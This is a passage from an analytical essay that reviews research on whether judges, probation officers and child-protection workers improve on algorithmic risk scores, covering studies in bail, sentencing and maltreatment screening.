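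Most of these judges therefore did worse than the official in the invented example who reverses answers blindly. The exact shares are less certain than this general result. The 69 percent has a margin of error of almost 28 points either way. The 90 percent has a margin of about 12 points, so the share of judges who beat the tool could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth.

Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 percent got into trouble, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7 percent if the judges had released everybody. This surprising estimate suggests that the people in jail were no riskier on average than the people the judges released. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 in every 100 defendants to about 15, because more people would have been free.

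Other aims do not easily explain why most of the judges did worse than the tool. The law in this city required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, though judges may not always comply. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at missed hearings, only at new arrests or only at violent arrests. They also split the defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, and at least 74 percent of the judges did worse than the tool in each group. A preference for releasing young defendants, for example, could not easily produce that result, because it would not make a judge worse at choosing which of them to release.

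The result for missed hearings also partly addresses the worry about biased policing. The tool was not especially sophisticated, and when the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning algorithm like Kleinberg's, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 percent.

The study tested discretion in a setting that left almost no room for empathy, which is an important limitation for the counterweight argument. The judges usually decided from a written report, before speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. The hearings were by video and generally lasted under five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. The study is strong evidence against letting judges override a score on the basis of a page of notes, but it cannot show what a judge would have added after listening to Denise for half an hour.

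### What the better judges noticed

The judges who beat the tool did so at least partly through skill. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second fairly well. They could not reliably rank individual judges, so they divided them into two groups. They labelled judges with at least a 90 percent chance of being worse than the tool "low-skill" and everyone else "high-skill", so the high-skill group could include judges who were probably worse than the tool. Even so, that group's misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

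The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, so they did not succeed by deferring to it more often. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, though nobody has established why.

Both groups also treated the recorded facts in much the same way. To see what else they were using, the researchers modelled each group's decisions from those facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they were getting something useful from additional information. The worse judges did worse than their model. Both groups had the same kind of report, with details of the charge, the defendant's address and any concerns a court officer had noted, but for the worse judges this additional information was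 mostly noise.

The worse judges were much less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing than the better judges to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, which did predict it. In a survey, they attached far more importance than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and money.

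They also reacted to other people's cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the worse judges lowered their release rate by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though the case gave them almost no information about the next defendant. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of the working paper, shows the rate about 12 points lower at its lowest. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Molly made the worse judges' mistake in the second of Snow's examples.

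The better judges were more likely to order supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim, and less likely to demand money. They may therefore not have been better at predicting misconduct. If treatment keeps some people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better than the tool at telling who is risky. Her help would still be valuable, but an agency could provide it without letting her override the score.

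### Probation officers who adjust the risk level

Probation officers have more contact with the people they assess than these judges did, and many of their tools include an override, which lets the officer raise or lower the risk level the assessment produces. Researchers can compare the original and adjusted levels to see which better predicts who reoffends.

Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent (2018) found that a widely used Canadian tool predicted reoffending less well after officers had adjusted its results. Thomas Cohen and two colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion about people on federal supervision in the United States. Officers there mostly used overrides to raise the risk level, often for people convicted of sex offences, who then reoffended at rates closer to those expected at their original level than at the new one.

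These results are evidence against the idea that officers who know people better will predict better, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A higher risk level usually brings closer supervision, and if supervision prevents some offences, a correct override will look like a false alarm. Agencies also sometimes require a higher level for certain offences, so an officer may be following a policy. And an officer who doesn't think a man convicted of rape is especially likely to reoffend may still raise his level, because she thinks another rape would be so terrible that even a small chance of it justifies watching him closely. If he does not reoffend, a researcher who counts every new offence equally will record her decision as a prediction error.

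### Judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Randomised trials avoid some of these difficulties because chance decides in which cases judges see a score. In one of the first, in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received the PSA in a random half of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial, found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions. It also found signs that the PSA made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated risky.

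Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, then asked whether the judges or the PSA made fewer mistakes. They used 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of the trial's total. They counted a decision as correct if the judge demanded cash bail from someone who would otherwise have got into trouble, or required only a signature to release someone who would not have. Judges who did not see the PSA disagreed with its recommendation in about 30 percent of cases, and those who did see it disagreed in about 25 percent. The judges' error rate was essentially the same whether or not they saw the PSA. Seeing it also did not make them noticeably better at choosing which of its recommendations to reject.

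The comparison between judges and the PSA alone had the opposite result from the one in Angelova's city. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judges' decisions did, and its overall error rate for violent offences was clearly higher. Both studies can be right because they measure different things. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while judges deciding without it demanded bail in about 25 percent. Only about 5 percent of defendants were later arrested for a new violent offence. A judge who demands bail from hardly anyone will make few mistakes about an outcome that rare, even if she cannot tell who is dangerous.

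The judges' advantage over the PSA may therefore come from demanding bail less often rather than from choosing the right people. Angelova and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their study by comparing judges and the tool at the same release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not make that comparison because they wanted to know which set of decisions would be better for a court. If the PSA's threshold for recommending bail is wrong, Dane County can change it without giving judges more discretion.

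Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, to decide the same cases from the PSA's recorded facts. It too required bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. This is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the full file, because Llama 3 was given only those facts.

In a newer trial in Utah, judges were much harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. In 52.7 percent of the cases they decided without the PSA, they demanded cash bail although it would have recommended release. When they saw the PSA, that figure fell to 46.1 percent, and releases without bail rose from about 18 to 24 percent of cases. Perhaps a lenient recommendation makes release easier to defend, which would be consistent with what Albright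 found among other bail judges in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

When the Utah judges were harsher than the PSA, they had apparently noticed something that its yes-or-no recommendation missed. In cases where the judge did not see the PSA but it would have recommended release, 9.8 percent of the people the judge released had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14 percent of those the judge required to post bail. The judges may have noticed something in the police officer's account of the arrest, or just in the criminal record. But the gap doesn't show that bail was the right decision, because most people in both groups had no new arrest, and time in jail could itself have affected what people did later.

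Imai and colleagues conclude that the better system depends on how heavy a burden one thinks bail places on the people who have to pay it. The heavier the burden, the stronger the case for giving these judges the PSA, because it made them more lenient. Together, the two trials undermine the general idea of a humane judge softening a harsh tool, since the judges were more lenient than the tool in Dane County but harsher than it in Utah.

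The Utah paper also points out that neither judges nor tools usually try to predict how bail would change a defendant's behavior. A risk score estimates only what will happen if the court releases the defendant without bail. Some people would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would get into trouble either way. Bail might stop a third group from offending and push a fourth into it, for example by making them lose their jobs. Two defendants with the same high score may therefore respond to bail in completely different ways. A judge who knows what keeps bringing one of them back to court might have a good idea which is which, but nobody has yet shown that judges can make this distinction.

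### Sparing the young in Virginia

Sentencing offers the clearest case of judges departing from a score for a reason other than prediction. In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of non-violent felonies so that judges could keep those with low scores out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced judges. People who barely qualified for a recommendation of diversion from jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of those with the recommendation, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

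The policy did not reduce the number of non-violent offenders in jail and prison, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending. One reason may be that reoffending is hard to predict. Even the researchers' best model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in it. Another is that judges regularly gave young defendants shorter sentences than their scores suggested, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime and so raised those scores a great deal.

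Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if the judges had always complied. Relative to older defendants, people under 23 would have seen their chance of incarceration rise by 15 percentage points and their sentences grow by 53 percent. The actual relative increases were 4 points and 12 percent. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) state that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the simulation also showed slightly more reoffending.

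Stevenson and Doleac think the long tradition of treating young offenders as less blameworthy is a more likely explanation for these judges' decisions than poor prediction. A researcher who looked only at reoffending might conclude that the judges were bad at predicting it. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the “black box”*, gives the example of a 19-year-old woman whose friends drew her into stealing a car one night. A judge who accepts that the woman is high risk and still spares her prison because of her age has decided that the risk does not justify the punishment, and has not made a predictive error.

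That decision may be wrong. If the woman steals a car next month, its owner will have a reasonable complaint, and a legislature could tell judges to give youth less weight. But the dispute would be about what young offenders deserve and how much risk the public should bear, which a better score couldn't settle. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions, which would mean that studies such as Kleinberg's exaggerate how badly judges predict. This reluctance probably explains only part of the gap between judges and the tool, since most judges in the city Angelova studied did worse than the tool even among defendants of similar age.

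The Virginia data cannot prove what the judges were thinking. Some may have believed that a teenager with a clean-cut manner was unlikely to reoffend. A court could find out by asking judges to write down, before sentencing, how likely they think the defendant is to reoffend. If a judge's estimate is close to the score and her sentence is still lenient, she is making a moral choice, which others can dispute. If her estimate is far below the score, the court can check later whether she was right.

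Such a record would also be useful for departures that few people would defend as moral choices. In the Virginia courts where the scores had most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. If judges recorded the same risk estimates for both groups but sentenced them differently, they could not explain the difference by saying they had noticed something the score missed.

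## What child-protection workers add to a score

The bail judges who did worse than their tool mostly worked from a short written report. Call screeners in child protection have more information. They hear what has just happened to the child, which many scores leave out, and they can look through the family's records themselves. If information that a score lacks improves overrides anywhere, it should do so here.

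Checking what workers add to a score is harder in child protection than in the courts. A court records every missed hearing, but a child whose case the agency drops may come to harm without anybody reporting it. Investigating a family can also change the outcome, by preventing harm or leading to a child's removal. Researchers have had to look for situations that avoid these problems, and a software fault in Allegheny County created one.

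### When the Allegheny tool showed the wrong scores

Some of the database queries behind the AFST wrongly returned zero instead of a figure from a family's records. The county discovered the fault some time after it introduced the tool, and until then some screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with recalculated ones. They left out reports the county must investigate by law, such as those alleging sexual abuse.

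Screeners did not simply follow the score on the screen. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, the county investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher than the one shown, but only about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

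Screeners were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The tool flagged families with the highest predicted risk of removal, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged report. The county investigated 57 percent of the reports that should not have been flagged, compared with 66 percent of all flagged reports, so staff dropped the mistakenly flagged reports only slightly more often than flagged reports overall.

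A later, longer paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, is more cautious about both results. The fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero makes no difference to a family with nothing on record, so the families whose scores were too low were mostly ones with a history. They may also have been in more danger for reasons the screener heard on the phone, in which case she could have investigated them without realising that the score was wrong. The later paper's data included only 41 mistaken flags. Those families seemed more likely to be investigated than similar families without a flag, and less likely to need services afterwards. That looks like automation bias, but 41 cases are too few to establish it.

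The screeners still had the correct records in the county's data system, and most had learned to read them before the tool existed. In many of the cases that the tool scored too low, they probably just saw the history it had lost. This was useful, but it took no special human insight, since a working query would have found the same history. We also can't learn much from the fault about whether screeners can improve on a working tool, because the researchers judged the screeners' decisions partly by how well they matched the score the tool should have shown.

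Newer staff may be worse at catching faulty scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without it. An agency that relies on its staff to catch these errors may need to keep teaching them to assess a family from the records alone.

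### Racial gaps with and without the workers

The screeners also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. With the tool in use, the county investigated 62 percent of reports involving a Black child and 53 percent of other reports, according to Fogliato and colleagues. If it had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent, a gap of 15 percentage points instead of 9.

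*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about the same county. It originally reported that the gap between the percentages of Black and white children investigated was 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for workers using it. In April 2022 the county told the researchers that its own analysts used different data, partly because the researchers' files sometimes had the wrong identification number for a child. The researchers repeated the whole analysis with new files. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The tool alone would have sent investigators to 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers using the tool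 investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points.

The accuracy result changed with the new data. In the first analysis, the tool's decisions were right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers' for 46.5 percent, judged by the outcomes the tool predicts. In the second, the figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

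The workers' explanations suggest that they were not necessarily thinking about race. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, describes a worker who looked at parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse. A prison term ten years ago, the worker said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Criminal history is one of the AFST inputs that may carry institutional bias, so a screener who ignores old convictions in every case will tend to narrow the racial gap, whatever her motive. Consistent with this, Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners responded to a higher score in much the same way whatever the child's race, and that the gap narrowed because they also considered other things.

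A narrower racial gap does not prove that screeners had good reasons for departing from the score. Suppose the county had followed the tool in 60 percent of cases and drawn lots in the other 40 percent, keeping the overall number of investigations the same. Drawing lots produces no racial gap, so the tool's 15-point gap would have shrunk to 9 points (0.6 × 15), the same as the screeners' gap. Any departure from the score that is unrelated to race will narrow the gap, even a careless one. To tell good judgment from noise, researchers need to know what happened to the children, and the reversal in the accuracy figures shows how little they can learn about that from the Allegheny comparison.

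Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, credit the tool with reducing disparities in the same county. They studied 79,725 reports made between 2010 and 2019, nearly all of them alleging neglect. Before the county adopted the AFST, reports involving a Black child were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving only white children. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. The gap in removals within three months of a report fell by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent, though that estimate is less certain.

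The two claims are compatible because they use different baselines. Cheng's team compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse's team compared workers using the tool with the same office before the tool was introduced. The counterweight argument depends on the first comparison, because finding out what people add to a score requires estimating what would happen without them. That comparison is theoretical, since the county never meant the AFST to work without people, and Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss it for that reason.

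| Racial gap in investigations (percentage points) | Staff without the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |

The rows differ somewhat in which cases they include, and the second counts children where the others count reports. The two studies that estimated the effect of using the tool alone found that it would have produced the widest gap. The three studies' results differ on whether introducing the tool changed the gap, since the first row shows no improvement and the third shows a fall of almost a third. One likely reason is that the first two studies used pre-tool data only from 2015 onwards, while Rittenhouse's team went back to 2010. The gap varied from quarter to quarter and was unusually small just before the tool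 was introduced, which affects the comparison more when the pre-tool period is short. Rittenhouse's team also found that the overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then widened again.

The improvement lasted among families with the highest scores, where the gap fell by 6 points. In most of those cases the tool's default was to investigate. Before the tool, screeners had been less likely to investigate a high-risk report about a white child than an equally high-risk report about a Black child, and the default reduced that difference. The share of reports that the county dropped, only for a child to be removed within six months, also fell, by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclose that they built the AFST under contract to the county, so it would be good for a team with no stake in the tool to repeat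 the analysis.

Results from elsewhere are mixed. Eiermann's *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (2024) covers more than a million investigations in 121 American counties. Agencies that adopted predictive tools confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poorer children and those at high risk.

### A trial in Colorado

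Randomised trials can show more about what happens to children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, chance determined whether a team could see a family's risk score. Like the AFST, the tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the current allegation. Teams did not have to consult it, but they did so in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

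Agencies' own records are a poor guide to whether children are safe, because an agency that investigates less will also find less. Grimon and Mills therefore used statewide hospital records to build an index of harm from six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, self-harm and avoidable emergencies. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams could see the score. By comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations above the others on the index, so the effect was about a ninth of that difference.

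Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 17 per 100 children to about 13. An earlier version of the study put the fall at 29 percent. Chance could explain either main result. If the score made no difference, an effect as large as the one on the harm index would occur about 5 times in 100, and one as large as the effect on injuries about 7 times in 100. Grimon and Mills have also corrected other parts of earlier drafts. They removed 544 children whose cases went to an overflow meeting where nobody consulted the tool, and they fixed a software problem that had made the narrowing of gaps in harm between social groups look much more certain than it was.

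When the teams saw the score, they protected more children by choosing different families to investigate within each range of scores. They investigated about 30 percent of families with or without the score, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring families more often. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the team had seen the score, which suggests that they missed fewer children in danger. Among children they did investigate, investigators found an injury in about 11 percent of cases when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 percent when they had not.

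The clearest sign of this comes from children with a score of 20, the highest possible, whom the teams chose not to investigate. These children went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above it when they could. There were few such children and the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that teams who knew a child had the highest score and still decided not to investigate usually had a good reason.

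Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes the teams wrote during their discussions. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words to do with urgency, history or change, such as "immediate", "prior" and "new". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the caller had said and what was different this time. The benefits were largest in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or talked for at least 15 minutes.

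If such a team handled Leanne's case, her score would summarise her past contact with the agency but would not reflect her mother's death in March, which left Ben with no one to mind him at night. A team that spends less time reading old files may be more likely to ask why Ben, who had been safe before, was now alone.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The frequency of certain words changed by only four points. When Grimon and Mills trained a model to predict from the topics in the notes whether a team had seen the score, its AUC was about 0.55, barely better than chance. Teams may also have written about history more often simply because someone had just read out a score based on it.

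The trial's evidence on race is weaker because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk far more often than other children with similar scores. With the score, they investigated the two groups at about the same rate. Some groups in that comparison had only a couple of dozen children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

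### What the trials compare

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a second trial, with 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and for a random group of cases they saw a risk score alongside the usual records. The score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and made little difference for the others. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and no sign that racial disparities had grown.

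The two trials are independent of each other, with different researchers, counties and families, but the makers of the Colorado tool were involved in its trial. Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool, ran it during the trial and supplied the data showing which families had been assigned a score. Grimon and Mills also describe their study as part of a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. The trial did have safeguards, since Grimon and Mills registered it in advance and took their main outcomes from hospitals.

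Scores helped in both trials, but apparently in different ways. In Northampton, supervisors did more for the children with the highest scores, as expected if they used the score to decide who needed help. In Colorado, teams did not, and they seem to have gained more from the discussion that the score prompted. The Colorado result is therefore better evidence that workers contribute something of their own. Some of the fall in later reports in Northampton might have happened even if the children were no safer, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting. Colorado's hospital records avoid most of that problem. Later reports there did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and Grimon and Mills consider such reports an unreliable measure.

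Both trials compared officials who had a score with officials who did not, and both groups were free to decide as they liked. Neither trial included cases decided by the score alone, and in Colorado the law would not have allowed any. The trials are therefore good evidence that officials do better with a score, but they cannot directly show that officials improve on the score alone.

To compare teams that had a score with the tool alone, Grimon and Mills simulated a county that investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They had to guess how much a visit would have helped children whom the tool would have selected but the teams did not, so they tried a range of values. They also assumed, in the tool's favour, that missing a visit would not have harmed the children whom only the teams selected. For realistic values, the teams with a score still did slightly better than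 the simulated tool, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation is too confident about children's safety. The two tied on that measure, but the comparison favoured the tool, so the result is still some evidence for the value of workers' judgment. The evidence on fairness is stronger. Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without it. As in Allegheny, decisions based on the tool alone would also have been more unequal than those made by people using it.

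A score may also produce smaller benefits in everyday use than in a trial. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States whose computer system could show the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Teams with the score investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families and handled some others less intrusively than teams without it. The score did not affect decisions about higher-risk families, and its influence faded over time. The study followed decisions more closely than children's safety, so it does not contradict the Colorado trial, but it suggests that a score's effect depends a good deal on the routines around it.

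### Corrections, context and a different aim

In these studies, workers seem to have contributed three things. The simplest is correcting mistakes in the data, as the screeners in Allegheny did. An agency needs somebody to do this as long as its software can fail, though better software reduces the work.

Context matters more. In both Allegheny and Colorado, the people deciding knew what the caller had alleged, but the original tools did not use that information. Grimon and Mills think this division of labour may have helped, because workers knew what the score covered and could concentrate on the rest. They also suggest that giving a tool more data does not always help when people make the final decision. But the division was partly accidental, since Colorado's developers could not use the text of new reports, which the state's servers did not hold. A tool that used the caller's account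 would remove some of the workers' advantage, and nobody has tested whether teams would still add as much to it.

Both tools predicted whether a court would remove the child within two years, while the workers had to decide whether the current report called for a visit now. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners said they looked mainly at the child's age and the allegation to judge whether the child was likely to be safe. Colorado law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history. A child with a long history should not be investigated if the new report describes nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect. Staff who depart from the score in these cases may still fully agree with its prediction.

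Even a correct prediction of removal does not show whether a visit would help. About 30 percent of the Colorado children with the highest scores had already been investigated in the previous year, and another visit might have added little. A child with a middling score whose circumstances have just changed might benefit much more. The Utah researchers made the same point about bail. The Colorado teams' choices are some of the best evidence so far that officials can judge whether a visit would help, because the teams prevented harm without investigating more families or choosing those with higher scores.

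Stapleton and colleagues conclude that judging workers by the outcome the tool predicts is like judging a player at a game "they are not actually playing". This is fair, but it could excuse almost any decision, because a screener who drops a dangerous case can always say she was considering something other than long-term removal. Hospital records are a better test because they bear on whether children are kept from harm, which is the aim of both the tool and the workers. On that test, workers with a score did better than workers without one, and there is no sign that following the score more strictly would have improved their results.

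None of these studies measured empathy, and the decisions left little room for it, because screeners and teams generally choose which families to visit before anyone has spoken to the parents about the report. Perspective-taking may have helped a team see what a grandmother's death would mean for a mother who works nights, but the team could also have worked this out by asking who looks after the child. The notes show more talk of custody and recent changes, but Grimon and Mills did not look for talk of feelings.

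A randomized trial could properly test what empathy adds to a score, but nobody has run one yet. Researchers could give every team the same score and records, train a random half of the teams in the kind of listening that Forrester's group taught social workers in London, and have them speak to parents before deciding. They could then follow the children through hospital records, as in Colorado. The trial would need to be large because the London training improved workers' skills only slightly.

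## How strict rules on using a tool affect judgment

The Colorado teams were free to consult or ignore the score and to make their own decisions. If Snow is right, they would have contributed less if the county had told them what to do with it. The fourth premise of the counterweight argument is that strict rules reduce what people contribute, and it is the only premise that bears on how strict the rules should be. It is hard to test because agencies often introduce a tool and the rules for using it at the same time.

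### From no score to a score that decides

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, ranks decision-making systems by how heavily they rely on an algorithm. At the lowest level, officials have no score. At the next, they see a score but get no advice on how to use it. At the third, they also get a recommendation, which they may reject. At the highest, a rule turns the score directly into a decision.

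A recommendation adds to the risk score a judgment about how much risk to accept. Two counties can both put Denise in group 4 of 6 for risk of missing court, but one can recommend releasing her without conditions while the other recommends weekly reporting.

The scale has no separate level for defaults that officials can override only with someone else's approval. Allegheny's rule for high-scoring reports is such a default, and it belongs between a recommendation and a binding score.

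| Arrangement | What it takes to depart from the tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No score | Nothing to depart from | Colorado teams in the comparison group |
| Score only | Nothing | Colorado teams that saw the score |
| Score with a recommendation | A few spoken words | Kentucky bail judges from June 2011 |
| Default that needs approval to reject | A supervisor's agreement and documented reasons | High-scoring reports in Allegheny |
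| Score that decides | Not allowed | Louisiana prisoners whose score is above low risk |

Snow's claim is about what happens as officials face stricter rules on using a tool they already have. Most research provides little evidence on this because it makes other comparisons. Studies in which algorithms outperform people usually compare the top row with the bottom one, and studies of officials who use tools mostly compare having no score with having one.

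Tighter rules might suppress judgment by forbidding the decision an official wants to make. Even if the rules allow it, she may have to spend time justifying it, or take the blame if it goes wrong. An official who seldom decides for herself may also lose the skill of judgment, or never acquire it.

### What Snow's interviews can support

Snow's own evidence comes from interviews with 13 children's services practitioners at four sites, about one American tool and two British ones. At two sites, staff had not yet begun using the tool in their daily work, so their answers were hypothetical. Each interview lasted about an hour and included three realistic cases for the practitioner to talk through.

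Snow classed nine of the 13 people as combining the tool with their own judgment, because they were willing to change a decision in response to it. Five ignored the tool and one deferred to it, with two people each counted in two groups. One of the nine said that a score of 20 on a report she had decided to drop "makes me think again a little bit".

Seven of the nine practitioners also showed signs of bias. In one case, the tool rated a boy low risk apart from his poor school attendance. The practitioners learned that colleagues had wrongly closed an almost identical case the week before, in which the child was being abused. Several said they would be more cautious with the boy as a result. Snow treats this as recall bias, but she concedes that she cannot rule out a reasonable response to new evidence. One missed case is some evidence that the tool misses such cases. Others would have treated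 the boy as high risk because they already believed that poor attendance was a sign of something worse, such as domestic abuse. Flexible rules may therefore have protected these practitioners' biases along with their expertise.

The only participant who deferred to a tool was using the simplest of the three, which raises flags by fixed rules. She first said that the number of flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags whom the participant had met and had no worries about, she said she would investigate at once. Snow suspects this was caution more than deference, since nobody in the study let a low score stop them from making a visit they thought necessary.

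None of this tests premise 4, because Snow did not compare strict rules with loose ones, and nobody she interviewed described moving from one to the other. Her statement that an overly prescriptive approach would probably undermine practitioners' humanness is an argument, not a finding. She also writes that, as of 2021, no empirical evidence showed that combining a tool with judgment gives better results than other ways of using it. The tools' designers set up the interviews, so they may have put forward their more cooperative staff. Managers had told at least one practitioner not to rely solely on the tool, which may help explain why so few deferred to it.

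The interviews contain one good example of judgment that a strict rule could prevent. A practitioner knew that her tool's data were out of date, so she used it only to pick out children who might need attention. Two weeks before meeting partner organisations, she asked them to gather fresh information about those children. An instruction to act on the flags as they stood would have ruled this out. But once she had invented the method, her agency could have made it a rule for everybody.

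Snow has better support for her more practical point, that staff abandon tools they cannot influence. Two practitioners complained about the same outdated data. One felt that nobody listened and stopped using the tool, while the other joined a pilot to improve the data and kept using it. Similarly, in experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers even slightly.

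### A recommendation that judges could reject in two words

In Kentucky, Albright could study the effect of a recommendation separately from the effect of the score behind it, which is rarely possible. Within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and could mention a risk level. The level came from a checklist, on which 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to demand money for the defendant's release.

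Under a law that took effect on June 8, 2011, release without money bail became the recommended decision for every defendant at low or moderate risk. The checklist used to score risk did not change. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation could depart from it by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk."

For a judge who already knew the risk level, the recommendation contained no new information about the defendant. Albright uses a simple model to show how it could still change the decision. The judge demands money bail when

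P(detained) × D < P(misconduct) × M

where D is what it costs the judge to have jailed someone who could not pay, and M is what it costs her to have released someone without bail who then misses court or is arrested again. Albright assumes that these costs are entirely a matter of reputation.

Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct if released and a 50 percent chance of staying in jail if the judge demands money bail. Let M be how bad misconduct would be for the judge, and D how bad it would be for her if the defendant stayed in jail. If M is 10 and D is 3, the expected harm to her is 2 from release and 1.5 from bail, so she demands bail. Now suppose the state recommends release. If something goes wrong, the judge can say that she followed the law's advice, so M falls to 6. The expected harm from release falls to 1.2, and she releases the defendant, even though the defendant's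 risk hasn't changed.

The judges behaved as the model predicts. In about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, the rate of release without money bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants started at 31 percent and rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Among defendants just above and below the 14-point cut-off, Albright found that the recommendation raised the rate by about 6 percentage points from a base of 16 percent.

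The law also required judges to hear the risk level, which had been optional, and this may have caused part of these increases. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she concludes that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. She found an increase of about 15 percentage points even for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could recognise as low risk without a checklist.

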